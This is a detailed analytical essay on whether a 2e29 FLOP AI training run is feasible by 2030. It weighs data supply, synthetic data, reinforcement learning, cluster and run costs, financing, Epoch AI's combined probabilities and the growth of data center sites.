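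Epoch also assumed that if there is more text than expected, there are probably more images and video too, which makes extreme totals more likely.

The high end now looks too generous because it counts all ten passes over the data at full value. By Chai and Xiong's measurements, repeated tokens lose half their value well before the tenth pass at this length of training. The low end is slightly below Epoch's central estimate for web text alone, so it roughly assumes that images and video contribute nothing.

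The range also leaves out some important uncertainty. Epoch used 20 tokens per parameter throughout. At Nesov's 240, every figure would be a twelfth as large, and the low end would be 5e27 FLOP. Epoch also left out all AI-generated data, and including it would raise the figures.

### Data that models generate

Developers already use AI models to write training data. This synthetic data works best when a correct answer is easier to check than to produce. For example, a model can write many solutions to a programming problem, and the developer can keep only those that pass tests. In other subjects, another model can judge the results, though less reliably.

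Epoch estimated how much compute it would take to replace natural text this way. Suppose a developer trains a model with ten times the compute of its predecessor, which has N parameters. The new model has √10 times as many parameters, so training it on one token takes 6 × √10 × N, or about 19N FLOP. The older model normally takes 2N FLOP to generate a token. Epoch assumed that it could match the new one's quality by reasoning step by step, which takes ten times as much compute, or 20N FLOP. Generating a token would then take almost the same amount of compute as training on it.

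Generating synthetic data would count towards the 2e29 FLOP. If about 1e29 went to generating the data and 1e29 to training, the model would need 580 trillion tokens instead of 820 trillion, and would not need new human text. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing around 100 billion tokens a day for all purposes, or about 37 trillion a year, so the training run would need about 16 times their yearly output.

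It is uncertain whether model-generated data would be good enough. Models reproduce common patterns more reliably than rare ones, so a series of models that each learn mainly from the previous one's output can gradually lose whatever was rare in the original data. Researchers call this model collapse. Epoch saw promising signs that checking the output could prevent it, but thought the evidence was mixed. If the checks are imperfect, generating more candidate outputs eventually stops improving the data, usually after 10 to 100 times the normal computation.

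A model trained in the 2030 run would be at less risk of collapse than one trained only on synthetic text, because the developer could still mix in more than 100 trillion tokens of good human-written text. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that many people believed the latest leading models already relied heavily on synthetic data.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs even less human data, because the model learns from its own graded attempts. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's R1 generated trillions of tokens of attempts during training from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers.

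A developer that has run out of text can therefore use its chips for reinforcement learning. For example, it could spend 8e28 FLOP on ordinary training with 500 trillion tokens, which would produce a model with about 25 trillion parameters, and the remaining 1.2e29 FLOP on reinforcement learning. If the model generates ten attempts for each one it trains on, it would produce about 1,850 trillion tokens of attempts and train on 185 trillion of them. At roughly R1's ratio of 100,000 generated tokens per human token, the developer would need about 20 billion tokens of problems.

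That is tiny compared with the web, but around a thousand times what DeepSeek used. The problems also have to be hard enough for the model to learn from, and there has to be a way to grade the answers. Epoch expects such problems to become especially valuable.

In early 2025, there were doubts about how much models could learn this way. Nesov describes a study that compared models before and after reinforcement learning by counting how often at least one of several attempts succeeded. The trained models did better with only a few attempts, but the original models overtook them at somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. This suggests the training mostly made models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. If that were also true of much longer training, most of the 1.2e29 FLOP would be wasted.

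The study covered only 150 to 450 training steps, however, so it is weak evidence about a run on this scale. Later in 2025, Epoch AI concluded that models keep improving with more reinforcement learning. It also expected much of the compute in a 10 GW run to go to generating attempts and synthetic data instead of training on existing text.

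## Whether anyone could pay for it

Epoch AI's forecasts for power and chips assume that somebody keeps paying for both, and the developer also has to pay for its share of the world's chips. A claim about what is technically feasible in 2030 therefore depends on money being available, but leaves open whether anyone would choose to spend it on one model.

### The price of the cluster

The cluster costs much more than the run, because the run uses it for only six months, while AI chips work for about four years and buildings last longer. Either the developer or a cloud company that rents out the cluster has to finance all of it.

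The 10 GW design that Epoch AI published in October 2025 gives a starting point. Its 51,000 racks of chips cost about $3 million each, or $150 billion in total, and the buildings cost another $90 billion. Together, the chips have the speed of 10 million H100e. A cluster of 16 million H100e would be 1.6 times as fast:

1.6 × ($150 billion + $90 billion) ≈ $380 billion

That price is for 2025 chips, and the same speed will cost less by 2029. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. But performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over a longer period, the gain was closer to Epoch AI's figure of 30 percent a year.

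More efficient chips need fewer buildings, though the buildings themselves don't become cheaper in the same way. The 2025 hardware would draw 16 GW and the 2030 cluster about 8 GW, so building costs fall from $144 billion to $72 billion.

| Gain in performance per dollar | Servers, if all bought in late 2029 | Servers, if bought a year earlier on average | Whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | $84 billion | $109 billion | $156 to $181 billion |
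| 49% a year | $49 billion | $73 billion | $121 to $145 billion |

Sevilla and colleagues reached a similar figure in a 2024 footnote. They estimated that the hardware would cost about $200 billion for a three-month run and roughly half that for a six-month run. They assumed that each year chips would become 44 percent faster and 10 percent more expensive, which would raise performance per dollar by 31 percent.

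Estimates of the price per gigawatt imply a more expensive cluster. The bank JPMorgan expects the industry to build 151 GW of data centers for $7 trillion between 2027 and 2031, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau*. That is $46 billion per gigawatt. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of about $50 billion, of which $34 billion is for computing equipment. At those prices, 8 GW would cost $370 to $400 billion. If the two figures count only the power that reaches the computing equipment, the total would be $285 to $310 billion. Epoch's estimate for Colossus 2 is also higher, at about $32,000 per H100e, a third more than in the 10 GW design.

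The lower prices may therefore be too optimistic, especially while memory is scarce. The rating agency Moody's expects shortages of chips and power to make American data centers slower and more expensive to build than planned, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026) reports. All these estimates fall between $120 and $400 billion, and $250 billion is a reasonable working figure.

### The cost of the run

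If the developer spreads $250 billion evenly over four years, a six-month run costs $31 billion. This is somewhat too low, because a chip is worth most when it is new. If its rental value falls as fast as newer chips improve on it, the first six months account for 19 to 23 percent of its four-year value instead of 12.5 percent, and the run costs about $50 billion. Electricity adds around $6 billion, at the 17 cents per kilowatt-hour that Sevilla and colleagues used. The total is between $37 billion and $56 billion.

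Cloud rents give a rough check on the cost. Epoch AI cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Its capacity rose from about 0.4 to 1.7 million H100e over that year, so it paid roughly $15,000 a year per H100e. At that rate, six months on 16 million H100e would have cost $122 billion. If rents fall by 2030 as fast as chip performance per dollar improves, the same amount of computing will cost $17 to $33 billion.

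However, the hourly rent for AI chips rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026 because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much capacity. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than it had spent on all its computing in 2025.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The run would cost about as much as OpenAI planned to spend that year on all its compute, including for research and serving customers.

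But a developer needs far more compute than the run itself uses. In the example where a developer puts a quarter of its chips into the run, its whole fleet is 64 million H100e, which would cost $130 to $260 billion a year at the same falling rents. To afford that in 2030, OpenAI would have to grow its compute spending 1.3x to 1.5x a year from the 2026 level. Its spending has recently been growing about 3x a year, and Anthropic's 4x.

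### Where the money could come from

Most of the money for AI data centers comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run cloud data centers on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their capital expenditure (capex) covers chips, buildings and other long-lived assets. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts it at $241 billion in 2024, rising to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026.

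The companies' own plans match the 2026 figure. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have told investors to expect combined capital spending of $720 to $745 billion that year, according to *Hyperscaler Capex Guidance Passes $700B for 2026* (2026). Meta raised the low end of its range during the year from $115 billion to $130 billion. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by TrendForce for nine companies, including four Chinese ones.

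| Forecast | Companies covered | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' consensus, from Vanguard | Hyperscalers | $777 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| Moody's | Five hyperscalers and CoreWeave | $800 billion | Over $1 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscalers, AI spending only | About $800 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| JPMorgan | All AI-related spending | Just over $700 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| TrendForce | Nine cloud companies | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |

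The consensus forecast is that hyperscalers' spending will stay flat from 2027 until 2030, at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year. Even without growth, they would spend $3.4 trillion from 2027 to 2029, and a $250 billion cluster would take about 7 percent of that. The industry as a whole can finance a cluster of this size. It would be harder for one developer to earn or raise enough to rent it.

Revenue growth has made spending on this scale much more plausible than it was in 2024. Sevilla and colleagues suggested then that a model earning more than $20 billion in its first year could convince developers and investors to keep scaling. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, and by May it was reportedly approaching $45 billion. Epoch AI calls the first-quarter pace almost certainly unsustainable, since tripling every quarter would mean 80-fold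 growth in a year. But much slower growth would be enough, because annual revenue of $260 billion, about six times the May figure, would pay for the whole fleet in the example at the higher price.

The possible reward is also very large. Sevilla and colleagues put the world's total labour income at about $60 trillion a year, so the fleet would cost less than half a percent of a year's worth. They argued that if AI could replace much human labour, it would make sense to invest trillions of dollars to capture even a fraction of that income. Investors might therefore accept years of losses, though nobody can promise them that outcome.

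### What a government could afford

A government could finance the run without expecting a profit. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. The Manhattan Project's peak spending, as a share of national income, would equal about $122 billion a year today. Epoch AI used the Apollo program's peak, which would equal $244 billion a year, to estimate what a national project could train.

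Epoch assumed three years of spending, with 80 percent going to hardware. An H100 gave 2.2e10 FLOP/s per dollar at 16-bit precision, and Epoch expected that figure to improve by 30 percent a year. The total speed is then:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2e10 ≈ 1.7e22 FLOP/s

Doubling this for 8-bit arithmetic and running the chips for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation gives 1.2e29 FLOP. The same cluster would do about 2.2e29 FLOP over six months, slightly more than the target.

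Epoch's chip price now looks high. It works out to around $45,000 per H100e, compared with $15,000 for the racks in the later 10 GW design. At the design's prices, one year of Apollo-sized spending would buy all 10 million of its H100e and the buildings, and at 2029 prices it would probably buy all 16 million. But a government buying that many chips at once would push up their price, an effect Epoch left out. A war over Taiwan might prompt a government to start the project, but it would also cut off most of the chip supply.

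The comparison with Apollo matters more for private companies than for governments. American hyperscalers together now spend over three times as much each year as an Apollo-sized project would. They are already investing on a scale that once required a national project, although the money is spread across many companies' data centers.

### When the leading developers run out of room

The case that spending cannot keep growing starts with the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world's total by taking a larger share of it. Once they use most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

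Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that keeping compute growth at 4x a year from that point would require capex to more than double every year, even with better chips. The required growth in spending is:

compute growth ÷ growth in performance per dollar

With gains of 30 to 49 percent a year, spending would have to grow 2.7x to 3.1x annually. Starting at $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $20 to $29 trillion in 2030, very roughly a fifth of the world's present output. Epoch concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated the whole economy.

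This is a convincing argument that the 4x trend must slow, but a weaker one against a run of 2e29 FLOP. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic reach about 80 percent of the world's compute only after five years, around the end of 2030. The remaining compute would run out sooner if four or five developers were growing as quickly. The run needs around 5 percent of the projected stock and the developer in the example has 20 percent, so that developer can reach the target while much of the world's compute still belongs to others.

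Nesov makes a related argument in *Slowdown After 2028*, based on the price of the largest training systems. That price grew about 2.35x a year from 2024 to 2026, from $4–5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 H100s to $22–28 billion for OpenAI's Abilene site. At this rate, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers $140 billion borderline plausible but thinks $770 billion is probably impossible unless AI is far more capable by then. Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which Nesov puts at 1.4x a year instead of 3.55x. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years.

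But the $140 billion system would already be nearly enough for the target. Nesov puts its speed at 1.5e22 FLOP/s at 16 bits, which equals 15 million H100e. Nesov estimates that it could do a run of 5e28 FLOP, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and about three and a half months of training. In six months at 8 bits, the same system would do about 1.9e29 FLOP. The slowdown Nesov describes could therefore begin in 2029 without preventing the run.

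Commenters on Nesov's essay disagreed about how sharp the slowdown would be. Nvidia charges far more for its chips than they cost to make, and one commenter expected competition to reduce the price of data centers by 30 to 60 percent. Nesov replied that even the largest possible saving would bring the 2,000-fold increase forward by only about three years. A one-time price cut of that size would still matter a great deal for a run in 2030. Another commenter warned that if spending on chips stopped growing, spending on chip research might stop too, and chips would improve more slowly.

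Longer construction times could also make investors more careful, because they have to commit more money before seeing whether the previous generation of models made money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the example of Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch expected in late 2029 or 2030, four or five years after the project began. Construction has since gone faster than Epoch thought, and it now expects Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028.

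### Debt and doubt in late 2026

Until recently, hyperscalers could pay for their data centers out of profits. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* finds that the five largest spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier. That was $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, and only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. IT-Online's *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (2026) reports that free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative at Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle. Alphabet's had been positive a year earlier, at $48.7 billion.

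The companies have borrowed to make up the difference. Oracle raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion from new shares during its 2026 financial year. JPMorgan expects AI-related companies with good credit ratings to sell $450 billion of bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026. It thinks this will be close to the most that debt markets can absorb. It therefore expects another $2.9 trillion over five years to come from equity, mostly hyperscalers' own cash flow.

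Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports that Moody's thinks most hyperscalers can carry more debt. At mid-year the five largest owed about $770 billion. They had also made $2.8 trillion of other commitments, including $1 trillion of data center leases that had not yet started. By the end of October, the commitments had passed $3 trillion, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Google accounted for over $1 trillion, about eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta for over $800 billion.

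These commitments make the companies more vulnerable if revenue is lower than expected, but they also make it harder to stop building, because a company that has signed a lease has to pay for the data center whether or not it fills it with chips. But some of the payments are spread over 30 years, and not all of the commitments are for AI, so it is hard to tell from the totals how much the companies will spend before 2030.

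Developers that rely on outside money are more exposed. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports Moody's view that a loss of confidence in AI would raise borrowing costs, mainly for smaller cloud companies and for AI developers. Epoch AI suggests that power companies see a risk that newer companies such as OpenAI will go bankrupt and default on long contracts, which is probably one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger partners to build data centers.

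Investors' doubts grew in November 2026, when a Bank of America survey of fund managers found that 52 percent expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 16 percent wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest figure since May 2020. The hyperscalers' customers seem more confident. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budget. Their plans for the next year are useful evidence about demand in 2027, but don't show whether they will still be increasing their budgets in 2029.

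### How much a plateau would matter

Several forecasters expect spending to level off in 2028, when developers would have to start ordering chips for the run. JPMorgan expects that in one quarter of late 2027 or early 2028, the outlook for the next quarter's spending will be roughly flat. *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects growth in cloud companies' capital spending to fall to 12 percent in 2028, and that Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics describes a scenario in which AI investment falls by about 10 percent that year. Alibaba has said it might lower its target of more than 20 GW of data centers worldwide.

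Compute would keep growing even if spending levelled off, because each year's money buys faster chips. The table below shows what different spending paths would mean for the run. It starts with 29 million H100e sold in 2026 and assumes that the share of spending that goes to chips stays the same. Like the earlier projections, it leaves out chips sold before 2026.

| Capex after 2026 | Gain in performance per dollar | Stock in use at the end of 2029 | Share the run needs |
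|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' consensus | 49% a year | 325 million H100e | 4.9% |
| Analysts' consensus | 30% a year | 248 million H100e | 6.4% |
| Up 25% in 2027, down 10% in 2028, then flat | 30% a year | 203 million H100e | 7.9% |
| Up 25% in 2027, halved in 2028, then flat | 30% a year | 147 million H100e | 10.9% |

The 25 percent growth in 2027 is the lowest forecast that Bloomberg reports, and it comes from the research firm Entext. The last row is a deliberately pessimistic case that none of these forecasters expects.

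On the consensus path, if chips improve at the faster rate, the world would have about 325 million H100 equivalents, close to the 335 million that TSMC's packaging plans imply. Flat spending after 2027 is therefore compatible with the central projection for chips. If chips improve more slowly, or spending falls moderately, the run would need 6 to 8 percent of the stock. The leading developer could reach that share if it had 30 percent of the world's compute instead of 20.

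If spending halved in 2028, the run would need almost 11 percent of the world's compute. A developer with a fifth of the world's compute would need more than all of its research chips for the run, in a year when investors had lost confidence in AI. The chips would exist, but it is hard to see who would finance the run. Such a crash is the most serious financial threat to the claim, and, as with a supply shock, it would do more damage if it came early.

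### Whether a developer would want one such run

A developer with enough money might still prefer to spend it on something else or, most obviously, to wait. If each year algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 30 to 49 percent more chip performance, a result that costs $50 billion to reach in 2030 would cost $11 to $13 billion a year later. A developer that waits may lose customers to a competitor that didn't, so waiting most benefits companies that are not trying to lead.

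The chips also have other uses. Anthropic earned nearly seven dollars of revenue for every dollar it spent serving its models in the first half of 2026. When customers are waiting for capacity, using chips for a training run means losing a lot of sales. Research needs more compute too, because AI agents now do some of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices customers pay, which was 62 percent more than in September. The heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 a day each. A thousand researchers at the median rate would use around $600 million worth in 250 working days. That is small compared with the cost of a $50 billion run, but at October's growth rate it would soon become large.

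When asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, OpenAI's researchers gave a median answer of 30 percent of their team's compute. That gives OpenAI a good reason not to put all its research chips into one training run.

New evidence on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text and other data, gives reasons both for and against the decision. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss measures how badly a model predicts data it has not seen, so lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has now fallen below 0.8.

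Most of that fall is recent. The newsletter writer thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the recorded loss differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The loss then dropped sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. METR, which evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

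Large pretraining runs may be worth paying for again. For most of 2023 to 2025, OpenAI improved its models mainly through later stages of training, and a developer could reasonably doubt that a much bigger pretraining run would repay its cost. That doubt is weaker now because, according to Pachocki, after OpenAI upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, its systems began to solve long-standing mathematical problems one after another.

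Better methods may instead explain much of the acceleration, in which case a developer could get the same improvement without a run of 2e29 FLOP. METR notes that standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to compute and data, would have suggested a slowdown. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, but this doesn't separate the effect of research from that of compute. Pachocki also thinks many further advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, which would give developers even more reason to delay such a large run.

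The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could come from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of data. thezvi thinks a measurement error is possible but unlikely.

Developers have used more compute even as their methods improved. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, while algorithms improved by roughly 3x a year. Developers mostly used the improvements to build better models with the largest budget they could justify, because their competitors were doing the same. As long as competition stays this strong, the recent fall in loss is therefore more likely to encourage large runs than to replace them.

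An agreement between developers could weaken that competition. Pachocki proposed that developers set common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and stay within them until they can monitor their models better. If the leading companies accepted such a limit and a 2e29 FLOP run would exceed it, they would have to postpone the run even if they could afford it.

Reinforcement learning offers a less risky way to reach the same total. A developer can pretrain a smaller model, keep adding reinforcement learning for as long as the model improves, and return the chips to customer use if it stops, rather than commit $50 billion to a single pretraining run and wait six months for the result. In an interview published as Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, one speaker thought developers could keep scaling at 5x a year if they used all of Stargate for one very long run, but still expected growth to slow within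 about two years.

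## Combining the limits, and the pace needed from here

A run of 2e29 FLOP has to clear every limit at once, so the chance that it is possible is lower than the chance of clearing any single limit. Epoch's 2024 report expresses more confidence in the combined result than its own ranges support.

### How the 2024 model works

For each uncertain quantity, such as the growth of chip production, Epoch AI chose a low, a middle and a high value to represent the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and fitted a flexible curve called a metalog distribution to them. It then ran a simulation that repeatedly draws a value for every input and calculates the largest training run each limit would allow. The middle 80 percent of the results for a limit form its 80% interval.

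Epoch's power limit is the larger of two estimates, because a developer can choose the better arrangement. One is the largest run possible on a single campus. The other is the largest run possible across several sites, which is set by either the available power or the links between the sites, whichever allows the smaller run.

A developer has no such choice with the four main limits, because the run has to fit under all of them. In each simulated future, the smallest limit therefore determines how large the run can be. If two unrelated limits each have an even chance of allowing 2e29 FLOP, the chance that both allow it is one in four. With four such limits, it is one in sixteen. The smallest limit therefore tends to be lower than the median of any of them. The effect is weaker if one limit is usually far below the others, or if the limits rise and fall together.

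Epoch allowed for some of this by assuming correlations between the inputs, on a scale from −1 to 1. It set the correlation between growth in US data center power and chip production at 0.5, because companies that invest heavily in chips will probably invest in power too. It used 0.7 between the amounts of text, images and video on the internet, and −0.7 between run length and the pace of chip improvement, since slower improvement makes longer runs more attractive.

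Two of the correlations in Epoch's table appear to have the wrong sign. The table lists a correlation of 0.5 between run length and growth in power, and the same between run length and growth in chip production. But Epoch's stated reason is that developers will train for longer when power or chips are scarce, which implies negative correlations. If the simulation used the printed values, its worst cases combined scarce power with short runs, and the intervals for power and chips are too wide. Correcting the signs would raise the low ends of both intervals without moving their middles much.

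### What probability the ranges imply

Epoch's text gives an interval for each limit but no probability for the combined result. Treating the logarithm of each limit as normally distributed gives a rough estimate of that probability. The power interval runs from 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP, and its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 2e29, so the run would have about an even chance of being feasible if power were the only limit.

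| Limit | Chance of allowing 2e29 FLOP | Chance of allowing 1e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 50% | 65% |
| Chips | 80% | 90% |
| Data | 82% | 87% |
| Latency | over 99% | over 99% |
| All four, if unrelated | 32% | 51% |
| All four, if power and chips always move together | 41% | 56% |

Epoch's correlations place its model between the last two rows. The implied chance of reaching 2e29 FLOP is between a third and two fifths, and the median combined limit is a little above 1e29 FLOP.

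These figures depend on the assumed shape of the distributions. Epoch's central estimate was that one developer could obtain 8 GW of power, more than the 6 GW it thought the run would need. Moving the middle of the power range up in that proportion raises the chance of having enough power to 56 percent, but the combined chance is still at most 46 percent.

Epoch can reasonably reply that it chose cautious inputs. It left out all data generated by AI models, and it assumed that the power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast. It thought a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more power by planning three to five years ahead. If generated data removes the data limit, the combined chance rises to between 40 and 50 percent. Calling the run "likely" then depends on a judgement that power is easier to expand than the simulation assumes,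 which is defensible but isn't a result of the simulation.

"Very likely" is much harder to justify. If it means a 90% chance, the low end of every interval has to be at least 2e29 FLOP. Even if data is no obstacle and power and chips always move together, the whole power range would have to rise tenfold and the chip range would have to double. More electricity alone could hardly produce the tenfold rise, because US AI capacity in 2030 would have to be around 300 GW instead of the 30 GW in Epoch's central case.

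A longer run or a larger share of the world's compute would raise both the power and chip limits, but neither can increase much. Epoch already allowed runs of up to nine months, and its assumption that a single run gets 26 percent of the world's compute now looks far too high. At 5 percent, the central chip projection supports less than a quarter of Epoch's median run. Faster growth in AI power capacity offsets some of this on the power side, but the evidence since 2024 doesn't show anything close to the improvement needed to justify "very likely".

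### How fast training runs still have to grow

Another argument for the claim is based on the trend in training compute. A summary of findings by Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x for yearly growth since 2020. If growth continued at even 4x a year, the largest runs would exceed 2e29 FLOP before the end of 2030.

Grok 4, still the largest known training run in mid-2026, used about 5e26 FLOP. When xAI released it in July 2025, it was ahead of the path in Epoch's 2024 report, which gives 2e26 FLOP for that month. The path reaches 1.6e27 FLOP by the end of 2026, about three times Grok 4's compute.

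To reach 400 times Grok 4's compute by the end of 2030, the record has to grow about 3x a year, counting from Grok 4's release. But if the record still stands at the end of 2026, only four years remain:

400^(1/4) ≈ 4.5x a year

Seventeen months without a new record would therefore raise the required growth from well below the historical trend to the middle of its range. Slower growth might then not be enough. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates growth of about 3.5x a year by multiplying the growth in spending (2.6x) by the growth in computation per dollar (1.35x). At that rate, counting from Grok 4's release, the largest training run would reach the target in spring 2030. If Grok 4 still held the record at the end of 2026 and growth resumed from there, the largest run would reach only 7.5e28 FLOP by the end of 2030.

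Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from autumn 2025, attributes the pause to a shortage of chips and to cheaper ways of improving models, especially reasoning training. Epoch's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. He said that using about half the company's chips for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI also had to serve customers and run experiments.

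Both causes should weaken with time. Developers have far more chips now, and reasoning training has become expensive enough that large pretraining runs may again be worth the money. You's forecast was still that no new pretraining run would reach 1e27 FLOP until 2027, though total training compute, including reinforcement learning, could pass that level sooner.

You also considered how fast a company can expand. Releasing a model 100 times as large every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he called unrealistic. He thought a release every three years, which requires about fivefold growth each year, might be feasible but still ambitious. Growth of 4.5x a year is close to the three-year pace, while growth of 3x a year would take a little over four years to produce a hundredfold increase.

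### What secrecy could hide

There may be an unreported training run larger than Grok 4, the largest known run. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to find candidates for its list of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, and for several of them, developers had published too little to estimate compute directly. If a larger run exists, less growth is needed to reach 2e29 FLOP.

| Largest run completed by the end of 2026 | Growth needed to reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030 |
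|---|---|
| 5e26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 4.5x a year |
| 1e27 FLOP | 3.8x a year |
| 2.5e27 FLOP | 3.0x a year |
| 1e28 FLOP | 2.1x a year |

Developers had the hardware for a larger run. In March 2026, the Amazon site at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, reached the equivalent of 690,000 H100s. At 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilisation, that is enough for about 4e27 FLOP in three months. A much larger run could also explain the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026, but so could better methods.

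Hardware also limits how large an undisclosed training run could have been. Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million H100e only around the beginning of July 2026. If it had trained only one model from then until the end of November, it would have completed slightly more than 1e28 FLOP. A developer could have exceeded that only by combining several very large sites. The last row of the table is therefore close to the most favourable case, and something between the second and third rows seems more plausible.

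The starting figure is also uncertain, because xAI's compute is an outside estimate. Transformer mentions suggestions that xAI had completed a 1e27 FLOP run, which it considers dubious, and other estimates closer to 1e26. If the true record were 1e26, runs would need to grow 6.7x a year from the end of 2026. These uncertainties make the growth in known runs a poor test of the claim until developers disclose more.

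### How fast the largest sites are growing

Data centers are much harder to hide than training runs because satellites can photograph them and builders need permits. Epoch AI finds a seven-month doubling time for the largest known site, which is equivalent to growth of 3.3x a year. The table shows how large a run some of these sites could complete in six months at 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilisation. The dates for Google's Goodnight site and Meta's Hyperion site are Epoch's projections.

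| Date | Site | Capacity (H100e) | Largest six-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 1.3e27 FLOP |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 3.8e27 FLOP |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 8.7e27 FLOP |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 1.9e28 FLOP |
| October 2027 | Goodnight | 2.0 million | 2.5e28 FLOP |
| January 2028 | Hyperion | 3.7 million | 4.7e28 FLOP |

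Hyperion could complete almost a quarter of the target in six months. The standard run needs 16 million H100e by the start of July 2030, so if Hyperion opens on schedule, the record for a single site would have to grow about 1.8x a year from then on. The next table shows when one site would reach 16 million at different growth rates.

| Growth in the record | Starting from Colossus 2 in November 2026 | Starting from Hyperion in January 2028 |
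|---|---|---|
| 3.3x a year | November 2028 | March 2029 |
| 2.5x a year | June 2029 | August 2029 |
| 2x a year | April 2030 | February 2030 |
| 1.5x a year | September 2032 | August 2031 |

Growth of 2x a year is just fast enough. Planned growth is only slightly faster, at about 2.2x a year, from 1.5 million H100e in November 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028. Sites that Epoch has not yet identified could still surpass Hyperion. Training at a single site would also require all 8 GW there.

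A developer that can train across several sites can get closer to 2e29 FLOP. The last projected capacities for the six Meta sites in Epoch's data add up to about 5.5 million H100e by January 2028, and those for Google's 17 sites add up to 6.5 million by April 2028. If either company could use all the chips at these sites for six months, it could train a model with 7e28 to 8e28 FLOP, more than a third of the target.

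If the run uses every chip a company has, each company would need 16 million H100e by July 2030, which requires growth of only about 1.5x a year after those dates. If the run uses half the chips, each needs 32 million H100e and growth of 2x a year. If it uses a quarter, each needs 64 million and growth of 2.7x to 2.8x a year. The totals leave out smaller sites and rented capacity, but Google's chips also serve its cloud customers, so a quarter is the most realistic share for Google.

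### Two other projections for 2030

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates the growth of hardware instead of training runs. It uses data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, each on a single campus, and measures the trend among the ten fastest at any time. Performance grew 2.5x a year, with more chips and faster chips contributing about equally. Hardware cost grew 1.9x a year and power 2x.

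Starting from Colossus in March 2025, with 200,000 chips and a power requirement of 300 MW, these trends lead to the following system in June 2030:

- two million chips, equivalent to 20 million H100s
- $200 billion of hardware
- 9 GW of power

At 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilisation, it could complete about 2.5e29 FLOP in six months, slightly more than the target. Pilz and colleagues thought a developer could get the chips and the money, but would struggle to get 9 GW in one place and would probably have to spread the run over several locations.

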